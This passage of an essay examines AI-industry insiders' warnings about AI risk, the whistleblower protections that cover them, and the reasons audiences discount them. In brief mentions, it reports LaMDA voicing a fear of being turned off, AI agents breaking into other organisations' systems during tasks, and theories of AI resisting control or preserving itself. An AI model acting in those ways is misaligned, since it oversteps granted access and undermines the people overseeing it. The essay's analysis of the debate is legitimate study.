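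### Timnit Gebru's paper

On 2 December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, said on Twitter that the company had forced her out. Google had asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models that she had written with Emily Bender and four others.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft paper that named four risks of language models. First, training used a great deal of electricity, and the benefits went to wealthy organisations while marginalised communities suffered most from climate change. Second, the training text had become too large for anyone to check for racist or abusive language. Third, companies were spending money on models that handled language fluently, leaving less for research that might lead to real understanding. Fourth, people could use the fluent text to fool others.

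Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". He said the authors had ignored newer work on saving energy and reducing bias, and had allowed only a day for internal review. His point about energy had some merit. The draft relied on a study whose most striking figure, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one model, came from a method that tries out many designs. A single training run of Google's BERT produced about two-thirds of a tonne. But the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the kind of work Dean said was missing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

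The two sides also disagree about how Gebru left. According to Fortune (2020), Dean wrote that she had offered to resign and that Google had accepted. Gebru said she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google cut her off before she got back. Vice reported that her manager, Samy Bengio, knew of no resignation, and that California law treats a worker in that position as fired. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In early 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had spoken up for Gebru.

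Nobody disputes Gebru's main claim, that Google wanted the paper withdrawn. The dispute is over Google's motive. The paper's predictions have had mixed results. The large models it described as a possible diversion from other research have since solved famous problems in mathematics, though nobody can say what the neglected research would have achieved. Its worry that people would be fooled came true within two years, and one of the first well-known cases was at Google.

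### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who had reportedly worked for Google's parent company for seven years, exchanged thousands of messages with the language model LaMDA and concluded that it was sentient, or able to feel. In April 2022 he sent Google's executives a record of their conversations. When he asked LaMDA what it was afraid of, it replied that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off". CNN (2022) reported that Google put him on leave in June and fired him in July for breaking its data-security rules.

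Google called his claim "wholly unfounded" and said LaMDA had been through 11 reviews. Outside experts with no interest in defending Google agreed that the claim was unfounded, including Mitchell, whom the company had fired. She said that systems like LaMDA imitate the way people express intentions in text, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. She and Gebru had earlier warned Google that people might believe such a system was sentient.

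Lemoine's job did not make his claim any stronger. He was not reporting something Google had done, and once the transcript was public, anyone could judge it as well as he could. A model trained on human writing would be expected to talk about fear of death whether or not it felt any, so the transcript is hardly evidence either way. Since scientists have no agreed test for sentience, nobody has strictly refuted him, but no evidence has emerged since to support him. He did not retract the claim, and he told Fortune (2023) that people might treat AI systems somewhat as owners treat their dogs, with responsibilities towards them.

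### Geoffrey Hinton's departure

Geoffrey Hinton was much harder to dismiss because he had shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for the work on neural networks that today's systems depend on. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after about a decade there. According to DW, he wrote that he left so he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that "Google has acted very responsibly".

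Hinton's warning was almost entirely a forecast, and he did not accuse his employer of wrongdoing. He said he had recently changed his mind about how well AI systems could reason. He expected them to learn manipulation from everything people had written, and so to get their way even without directly controlling any machinery. He thought this threatened human survival and was not sure there was a solution.

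Mitchell was angry that Hinton had not spoken up while he had power at Google, especially when the company pushed Gebru out. In an Associated Press report that Fortune carried, she listed discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography of women as harms already happening, and said Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off". This is a serious criticism of his priorities, though it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right. It also points to how little he lost by leaving, since he was retiring with his reputation intact and Gebru had lost her job.

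Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the design behind most language models and ran an AI company in which Hinton had invested, attacked the substance of the warning, calling such fears "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Bengio mostly agreed with Hinton, though he was the only one of the three prizewinners who had never taken a job at a large technology company, so the forecast did not depend on anything Hinton had seen inside Google. Three years later, companies' AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems while pursuing a task. These break-ins make loss of control easier to imagine, but they fall far short of the catastrophe Hinton described, and his larger forecast remains unresolved.

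### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

Later the same month it became harder to tell an insider's warning from a company's own message. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first. Hinton and Bengio signed, but so did Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. James Manyika, who had praised Google's Bengali program on *60 Minutes* six weeks earlier, also signed.

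Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute Gebru had founded, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to someone in a fight shouting "hold me back!" but later wrote that most of them meant well. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, said that many people in the field had held these fears privately and that the statement let them say so.

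Some evidence supports Hendrycks's view. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the signatories were professors with no AI product to sell. Marketing is therefore a poor explanation for the statement as a whole, though a widespread fear can still be mistaken.

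Signing required little of the executives. The sentence gave no probability, date or mechanism for extinction, and included no call to stop building anything. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that Amodei put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, while raising $7.3 billion for his company. He may well have believed it. But anyone who already suspected the companies of selling fear could now point to a document that their executives had signed alongside people who had nothing to gain.

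### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, the rules and institutions for handling advanced AI. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

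The public learned of the agreement in May, when Kelsey Piper of Vox published its terms. In the passage Willison quotes, Piper wrote that it barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published leaked documents, including a termination letter that gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, as Hasnain recounts. Kwon admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on company papers from April 2023. When one former employee hired a lawyer, the company changed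 its threat and said he could be barred from selling his shares.

These documents prove that the clause existed and that OpenAI used it to press people into signing. They are weaker evidence of what Altman knew, since executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2025, when he and eleven other former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge", according to Fortune (2025). Markov had been in a position to hear what Altman told staff, but by then he worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

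OpenAI changed its paperwork and released most former employees from the promise. If it has kept its word about vested shares, Kokotajlo's refusal cost him nothing, but he could not have known that when he refused.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling systems more intelligent than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained by August. He said he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, but he described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about risks.

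OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, but it dissolved the superalignment team. Some of the remaining members moved to similar work elsewhere in the company, so the head count alone does not show how much research stopped. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence and not ready for it. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and LeCun thought it was decades away. The question is still open, but "decades" looks much less likely now that AI has solved famous problems in mathematics.

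### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, endorsed the letter.

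The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and have little duty to share it. They wrote that the usual legal protections did not help them, because those cover reports of lawbreaking and most of the risks they feared broke no law. They asked the companies to promise four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements against criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by holding back money people had earned;
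- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let current and former staff raise concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The letter described surprisingly few incidents. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) predicted that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed, but acknowledged that the signatories' agreements with OpenAI might explain the lack of detail. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times article about the letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

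In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. The test bypassed the safety board that Microsoft ran with OpenAI, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft had told the British government in 2023 that the board had reviewed GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed the model after the Indian test, but the New Yorker's report supports Kokotajlo's claim over Microsoft's denial. The report is less damaging to OpenAI than to Microsoft, because OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

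The same investigation drew on memos that Sutskever had compiled and on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the New Yorker's writers described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Tech Brew adds that the documents support the charge that OpenAI gave up safety commitments as it grew. Both men wrote them while still at OpenAI, before founding competing companies, so a wish to promote a rival business cannot easily explain them, but they record only one side of the dispute.

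"The OpenAI Files", an earlier collection published by two watchdog groups in June 2025, deserves less weight as confirmation. Nolan (2025) reports that it drew on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. The collection made this material easier to find, but repeating an accusation from a newspaper does not add a second source for it.

### The departures of early 2026

Several more people left in the first half of 2026 and explained why, or their disputes with their employers became public. CNN (2026) reported on the February cases, Michigan Public (2026) on Caitlin Kalinowski in March, and Alex Turner gave his own account in Transformer.

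| Person and post | Complaint | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Zoë Hitzig, researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT could exploit what users confide to it | The advertising plans, but not yet the predicted manipulation |
| Ryan Beiermeister, safety executive, OpenAI | Opposed an "adult mode" with sexual content; OpenAI then fired her | The dismissal, but not the reason |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of a safeguards research team, Anthropic | Constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" | Very little, as he named no particular decision |
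| Caitlin Kalinowski, robotics, OpenAI | The company announced a Pentagon deal before defining limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | The deal, and any limits published with it |
| Alex Turner, research scientist, Google DeepMind | Google signed a Pentagon deal without real limits | Wording of the contract that reached the press |

Sharma's letter drew the most dramatic headlines because he wrote that "the world is in peril". In the rest of the sentence, which got less attention, he attributed the peril to a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one (Business Today, 2026). Anthropic thanked him and said he had not been in charge of safety for the whole company. OpenAI said it had fired Beiermeister for discriminating against a male employee, not for anything she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and outsiders cannot tell who is right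 without the personnel file.

CNN's report also covers two founders of xAI, Musk's AI company, who left within a day of each other that week. Neither gave a clear reason, and Musk said he had reorganised the company. Staff also leave for money, after quarrels, or because somebody forced them out, so the number of departures is not a reliable measure of alarm, though people sometimes cite it as one.

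Turner's complaint is the easiest to check against a text. He wrote that Google's contract had "no restrictions against use for killer robots or mass surveillance". According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but also says that Google cannot veto lawful uses. Turner therefore overstated how permissive the contract is, though he has a fair point about its effect, because Google has little power to enforce the limits. He was right in an earlier argument with senior managers, who insisted that Google would not sign such a deal at all. Forecasts about an employer's next move can sometimes be checked within weeks, unlike forecasts about machines that do not exist yet.

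Some worried employees raised their concerns without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down the automation of AI research. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months later. Companies can dismiss one person who leaves as disgruntled more easily than they can dismiss 1,300 current employees.

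### Legal protection

Some of what the 2024 letter asked for is now law in California, where many of these companies are based. The state already protected employees who reported lawbreaking to a public authority or a superior. In September 2025 the governor signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It also protects certain employees of companies that train the largest models when they report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

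The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes how the law protects staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on their response, and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a concern contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

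The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or an escape from human control. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count. Hitzig's concern about advertising would therefore fall outside the definition, and Kalinowski's and Turner's concerns about the Pentagon probably would too. Contractors, who often do safety testing, have no protection because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

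The law largely provides the anonymous channel the letter asked for, but it does little for people who want to speak in public. A company may not use a contract to stop these employees from going to the attorney general. The section does not cover going to a newspaper, which is what Kokotajlo and most of the others did.

One provision bars the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage them, and protects any employee who reports such a statement to the authorities. The institute says this lets employees correct their employer's safety claims for the first time, though only to officials. The provision exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which will make many disputed claims hard to pursue.

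The United States does not yet have a federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would not protect someone who goes to the press. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes adding that protection for cases where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious.

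## Why insider warnings are discounted, and whether the reasons hold

Laws that protect people who warn about their employers cannot make anyone believe the warning. Listeners have to judge whether the speaker is honest and whether the speaker knows enough to be right. Psychologists were studying how people make these judgments decades before the first AI company insider spoke up.

### Honesty and knowledge

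In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students what looked like a newspaper interview about the criminal courts. The speaker was either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal, and he argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he asked for weaker courts, which would have helped him. When he asked for stronger ones, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Testimony against interest, meaning a statement that could harm the speaker, can make up for a poor reputation.

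Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken showed in 1978 that listeners discount speakers for two separate reasons. They may suspect knowledge bias, where a speaker is sincere but sees only part of the truth, or reporting bias, where a speaker knows the truth but has reasons not to tell it. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the experiment. Participants read about a small western town whose main company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it slowly and risk permanently ruining the local river. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

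The researchers varied what readers knew about the lawyer's past and his audience. Readers who learned that he had worked for environmental interests thought him sincere, but they attributed his position to his background and gave it less weight. Readers who learned that he was addressing environmentalists and tourist businesses suspected him of saying what his audience wanted to hear and rated him insincere. He was more persuasive when he spoke against his own background or to the company's workers.

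People may suspect an AI executive with shares to sell of reporting bias, which means misrepresenting what one believes. If a researcher has spent years among colleagues who all fear the technology, people may instead suspect knowledge bias, which means that the beliefs themselves are distorted. Giving up the shares would address only the suspicion of dishonesty.

Wood also suggested that speaking against expectation may not help a speaker whose position is very far from the listener's own, because the listener may assume bias rather than believe that the facts led the speaker there. A prediction of human extinction within ten years is that far from many people's views.

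A biased source can still be useful. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) defined a source's expertise as how closely its reports track the truth, and its bias as the expected gap between its reports and the truth. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased, but anyone who knows about the error can subtract it. Nobody can correct extinction warnings this way, because there is no record of past warnings to compare with what happened.

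Discounting may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They credited one article, on atomic submarines, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared.

### Danger as a selling point

Critics most often dismiss warnings about AI by arguing that the warnings help sell it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls extinction talk "criti-hype" because it implies that a machine powerful enough to kill everyone also deserves an enormous share of society's money. He accepts that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, believe what they say. In his view, the risk is also their reason to keep building, since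 they think less careful people would otherwise do it.

In the Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, also argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, "intentional or not". He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely answer some work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, and he thinks investors on that scale expect the most powerful technology in history.

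Anyone who makes the argument in this form accepts that the speakers are honest, and a profitable belief can still be true. But the argument does suggest how a knowledge bias could develop. A company that raises money by describing its product as world-changing will attract people who already think so and has little reason to promote those who don't.

The best evidence that a company would use danger in its advertising is a commercial that Anthropic ran during a World Cup quarter-final in July 2026, described in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026). It opens with a burning house, a voice asks who will "hit the brakes if we need to", and it then cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions." Anthropic was selling its own conscientiousness more than the power of its software. The advertisement drew mockery online,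 and Sam Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire.

Most AI advertising looks different. Serazio studied more than seventy recent commercials and reports themes such as empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter. Some people in the industry also think talk of danger loses them customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed such rhetoric for a petrol bomb attack on Altman's home. Both men want less of this talk and may exaggerate its effects, but they would have little reason to complain if it were good for business.

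In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares AI firms to a Ford Motor Company that warns its trucks might burst into flames but says it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison makes the companies' excuse look weak. It also counts against the marketing theory, since Ford would never say this because nobody would buy the truck. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) suggests that investors may react differently from customers. A researcher could test this by measuring how the share prices of listed AI companies move after a prominent warning.

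The timing of the warnings only partly fits the theory. Dario Amodei gave high estimates of the risk while raising billions for Anthropic. But in October 2024, when the company was also looking for money, he published a long, hopeful essay about curing diseases and ending poverty.

Another version of the argument is that companies want regulations that only they can afford to follow. In May 2023 Altman suggested that the American government license the developers of powerful models. According to The Conversation, Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival firm Stability AI, called licences a kind of "moat", meaning a defence against competitors. That is a good reason to read a company's proposed rules closely, but the regulations that followed have not all favoured large companies. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, so newcomers carry a lighter burden.

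The marketing argument is strongest against serving executives. It explains little about someone who resigns and asks the company to stop.

### Kept shares and late departures

Critics of people who resign from AI companies tend to point to the shares they kept. A former employee who still owns shares gains if the price rises, but this is a reason to doubt a warning only if the warning raises the price. A warning that scares off customers or brings in regulators goes against the shareholder's financial interest. Anyone who cites the shares as a motive is therefore relying on the uncertain argument that warnings work as marketing.

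In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng argues that even well-informed people have incentives to predict disaster. Somebody who leaves a famous laboratory with a frightening message can expect interviews and invitations, and perhaps a job at an organisation working to prevent the danger. So observers should ask what the person gave up by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, gave better evidence of his honesty than someone who retires at 75.

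Others complain that the speakers stayed too long. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* puts the moral objection in its title. Someone who was paid to help build something for ten years does have to explain why. Still, this bears on the forecast only if it shows that the speaker never believed it, and the explanation Seymour gives, fear of a less careful competitor, is consistent with belief.

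Staying also gives people something to report. An employee who left in the first week would have clean hands and no evidence.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how a speaker's honesty and knowledge affect how strong a warning is as evidence. Suppose a listener starts by giving some AI danger a 10 per cent chance of being real. This figure, called a prior, is invented, as are the other numbers in the example.

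In a hypothetical set of 1,000 situations that look the same to the listener, the danger is real in 100. An executive, who may have other motives for talking about danger, warns in 60 per cent of the real cases and 30 per cent of the others. That produces 60 correct warnings and 270 false ones, so 18 per cent of the warnings are correct.

If speaking meant giving up a fortune, few employees would warn of even a real danger, so the probability of a warning would be 0.2. Hardly any would warn of a danger that was not real, so the probability in that case would be 0.02. This gives 20 correct warnings and 18 false ones, or 53 per cent correct. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if it is not, has risen from 2 to 10.

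The figure of 0.02 is right only if people who make such a sacrifice are seldom mistaken. If sincere error is common among them and the true figure is closer to 0.1, there are 90 false warnings and 20 correct ones, and the chance that a warning is correct falls back to 18 per cent.

| Speaker (all figures invented) | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance the danger is real, after the warning |
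|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 18% |
| Leaver who is seldom mistaken | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 53% |
| Leaver who is often mistaken | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 18% |

A sacrifice can therefore settle doubts about a person's honesty but not about their knowledge. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller were so sure the world would end that October that they left their crops in the fields.

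The calculation also assumes that the listener follows one particular employee, but the news reports whichever employee speaks out. If 100 people leave a company and each has a 0.02 chance of warning about a danger that is not real, the chance that at least one will warn is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. At least one warning is therefore almost as likely without the danger as with it, and hearing of one would raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real only from 10 to 11 per cent. The share who warn is far more informative, since on these figures about 20 of the 100 would speak out if the danger were real and about 2 if it were not.

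### Expertise on society and war

Besides software, a forecast of human extinction depends on how governments would react, how armies protect their weapons and how hard it is to start a pandemic, and people don't learn any of this by building language models. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) therefore separates what insiders are in a position to report from what lies outside their expertise.

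An insider's forecast can depend heavily on questions outside their expertise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an insider gives a 90 per cent chance that someone builds extremely capable AI, a 50 per cent chance that it then resists control, and a 20 per cent chance that it then defeats every human attempt to stop it. Multiplying these gives 9 per cent. If an expert on war and public health persuaded the insider to lower the last figure to 2 per cent, the total would fall to 0.9 per cent without any change in the technology.

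The best reply to this objection is that no one has all the necessary expertise. A general knows how armies protect their weapons but not what an AI system might be able to do in five years, and insiders have an advantage on that question. People without that advantage have often predicted that AI advances would come later than they did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than ten years before forecasters had predicted. The objection is therefore a reason to consult more kinds of experts and to ask insiders which steps of the argument their expertise covers.

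Surveys of the wider field offer a partial check on what the companies' own staff say. A 2023 survey approached about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 replied, roughly one in seven. Half of those who answered put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the danger for granted. If many doubters refused for the same reason, the published figures are too high.

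### One culture and its witnesses

People who fear AI and people who celebrate it often come from the same circles. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) treats them as one sect whose members all expect enormous change soon and disagree only on whether it will be good. Seymour traces the fear of extinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Members of its online forums have long shared estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe.

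The origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true, but a shared origin affects how much weight agreement deserves. Using the invented figures from the calculation, suppose two employees leave and the evidence from each has a likelihood ratio of 10. If they reached their views separately, the ratios multiply to 100, and the listener's probability rises from 10 per cent to 92 per cent.

But suppose the two insiders read the same essays and talked over lunch for years. Then if the first is wrong, the second is probably wrong in the same way. Once the first has warned of a danger that is not real, the second might do so with probability 0.15 instead of 0.02. The second would warn of a real danger with probability 0.2, so the extra warning is only about 1.3 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. It raises the listener's estimate that the danger is real from 53 per cent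 to 60.

The same reasoning applies to the employees who signed the July letter. The number of signatories makes personal grievance a less likely explanation, but it does much less to rule out a shared error. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with different training, employers and funding. Yoshua Bengio's support adds some weight to Geoffrey Hinton's warning because Bengio had never taken a job at a large technology company, though the two men had worked in the same field for decades. Doubters also influence one another, so a consensus among people who all dislike the technology companies deserves the same discount.

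*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found two groups in a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Experience of building AI therefore does not by itself produce alarm.

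The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety theory, while the most worried were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning methods. Overall, 63 per cent of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that avoiding being switched off and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals.

Field thinks the pattern means that better explanations would help, but it could equally mean that people who already worry go and read the theory. His sample cannot show which is right, because only about a tenth of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme he belonged to. Despite the differences between the groups, about three-quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

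Seymour's argument for the tool view in his Jacobin essay does not depend on anyone's motives. He writes that a language model, like a thermostat, has no internal goals. In his view, the word "goal" only describes a regularity in the model's output, and he accuses the pessimists of treating that description as a cause that can generate further goals, such as staying switched on. He is right that this step needs evidence. But a chess program can beat its opponent without an inner life, and the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in July did damage whether or not they wanted anything. The danger depends on how such systems behave in new situations, which researchers can test.

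### Earlier alarms

Serazio opens his article with alarm about a new model, researchers warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and an open letter calling for an immediate halt, then reveals that these events date from March 2023. The companies ignored the letter and spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and civilisation has survived. The fears about GPT-2 in 2019 also came to little at the time.

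How much this should reassure anyone depends on what the earlier speakers predicted. Suppose someone predicts a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within a decade, spread evenly over the years. The chance of getting through the first three and a half years unharmed is 0.9 raised to the power 0.35, or about 96 per cent. Someone who began by giving equal odds to this forecast and to no danger at all should now give the forecast 49 per cent and no danger 51 per cent. The odds barely change because a quiet few years were likely on either view. Survivors will also always find that past extinction warnings did not come true, since nobody would be left to record one that did.

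Predictions about smaller and nearer events, by contrast, can be publicly proved wrong. The propaganda that OpenAI's staff feared in 2019 did appear, but only years later. People have some reason to doubt a speaker who got such predictions wrong, or who keeps repeating a warning without saying what should have happened by now.

### Present harms

Many critics object mainly that the forecast of extinction distracts from other problems. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, lists pollution, fake nude images and disinformation among the harms that people already suffer while the industry talks about the apocalypse. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of extinction misdirects both opposition and regulation.

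Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of present harms such as discrimination, or as a benefit. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but remained just as worried about present harms. Every group was much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. Gilardi said in the university's announcement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

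The experiments are good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks, but they did not cover parliaments or newspapers, where time and space are limited. SB 53 gives the critics some support, since its protections leave out concerns like Zoë Hitzig's about advertising. But people harmed by current systems and people afraid of future ones often want the same things from a company, such as outside testing and honest accident reports.

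### Tests of AI warnings

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several themes for messages about AI on 1,063 respondents for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand safer AI. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while those about extinction ranked last in every demographic group.

They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and struggle to care about a danger with no link to their own lives. These explanations come from earlier psychology, and the message test could not confirm them. Respondents might also think extinction is unlikely, or that they can do nothing about it. Whatever the cause, the result counts against the marketing argument, at least where the public is the customer. The result also predates the arguments of summer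 and autumn 2026, when far more people were hearing about the subject.

A live audience responded more strongly. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University and then took questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the chance that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent.

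The median exaggerates the change, because respondents chose among broad bands and a few people raising their answers can move the median up a whole band. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the audience did not change their answer. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raising their answers and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their answers and two lowered them, which is too few to mean much.

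These people had given up an evening to hear about a book with that title, and their starting estimate was ten times the median that AI researchers had given in 2023. They answered straight after the talk, there was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the survey's two authors. The event shows that an hour of argument can raise a willing listener's estimate, but not that the new estimate is better. *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study, has similar limits. After spending about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79 per cent of its participants said they were more concerned, but the study relied on their own reports of how their views had changed.

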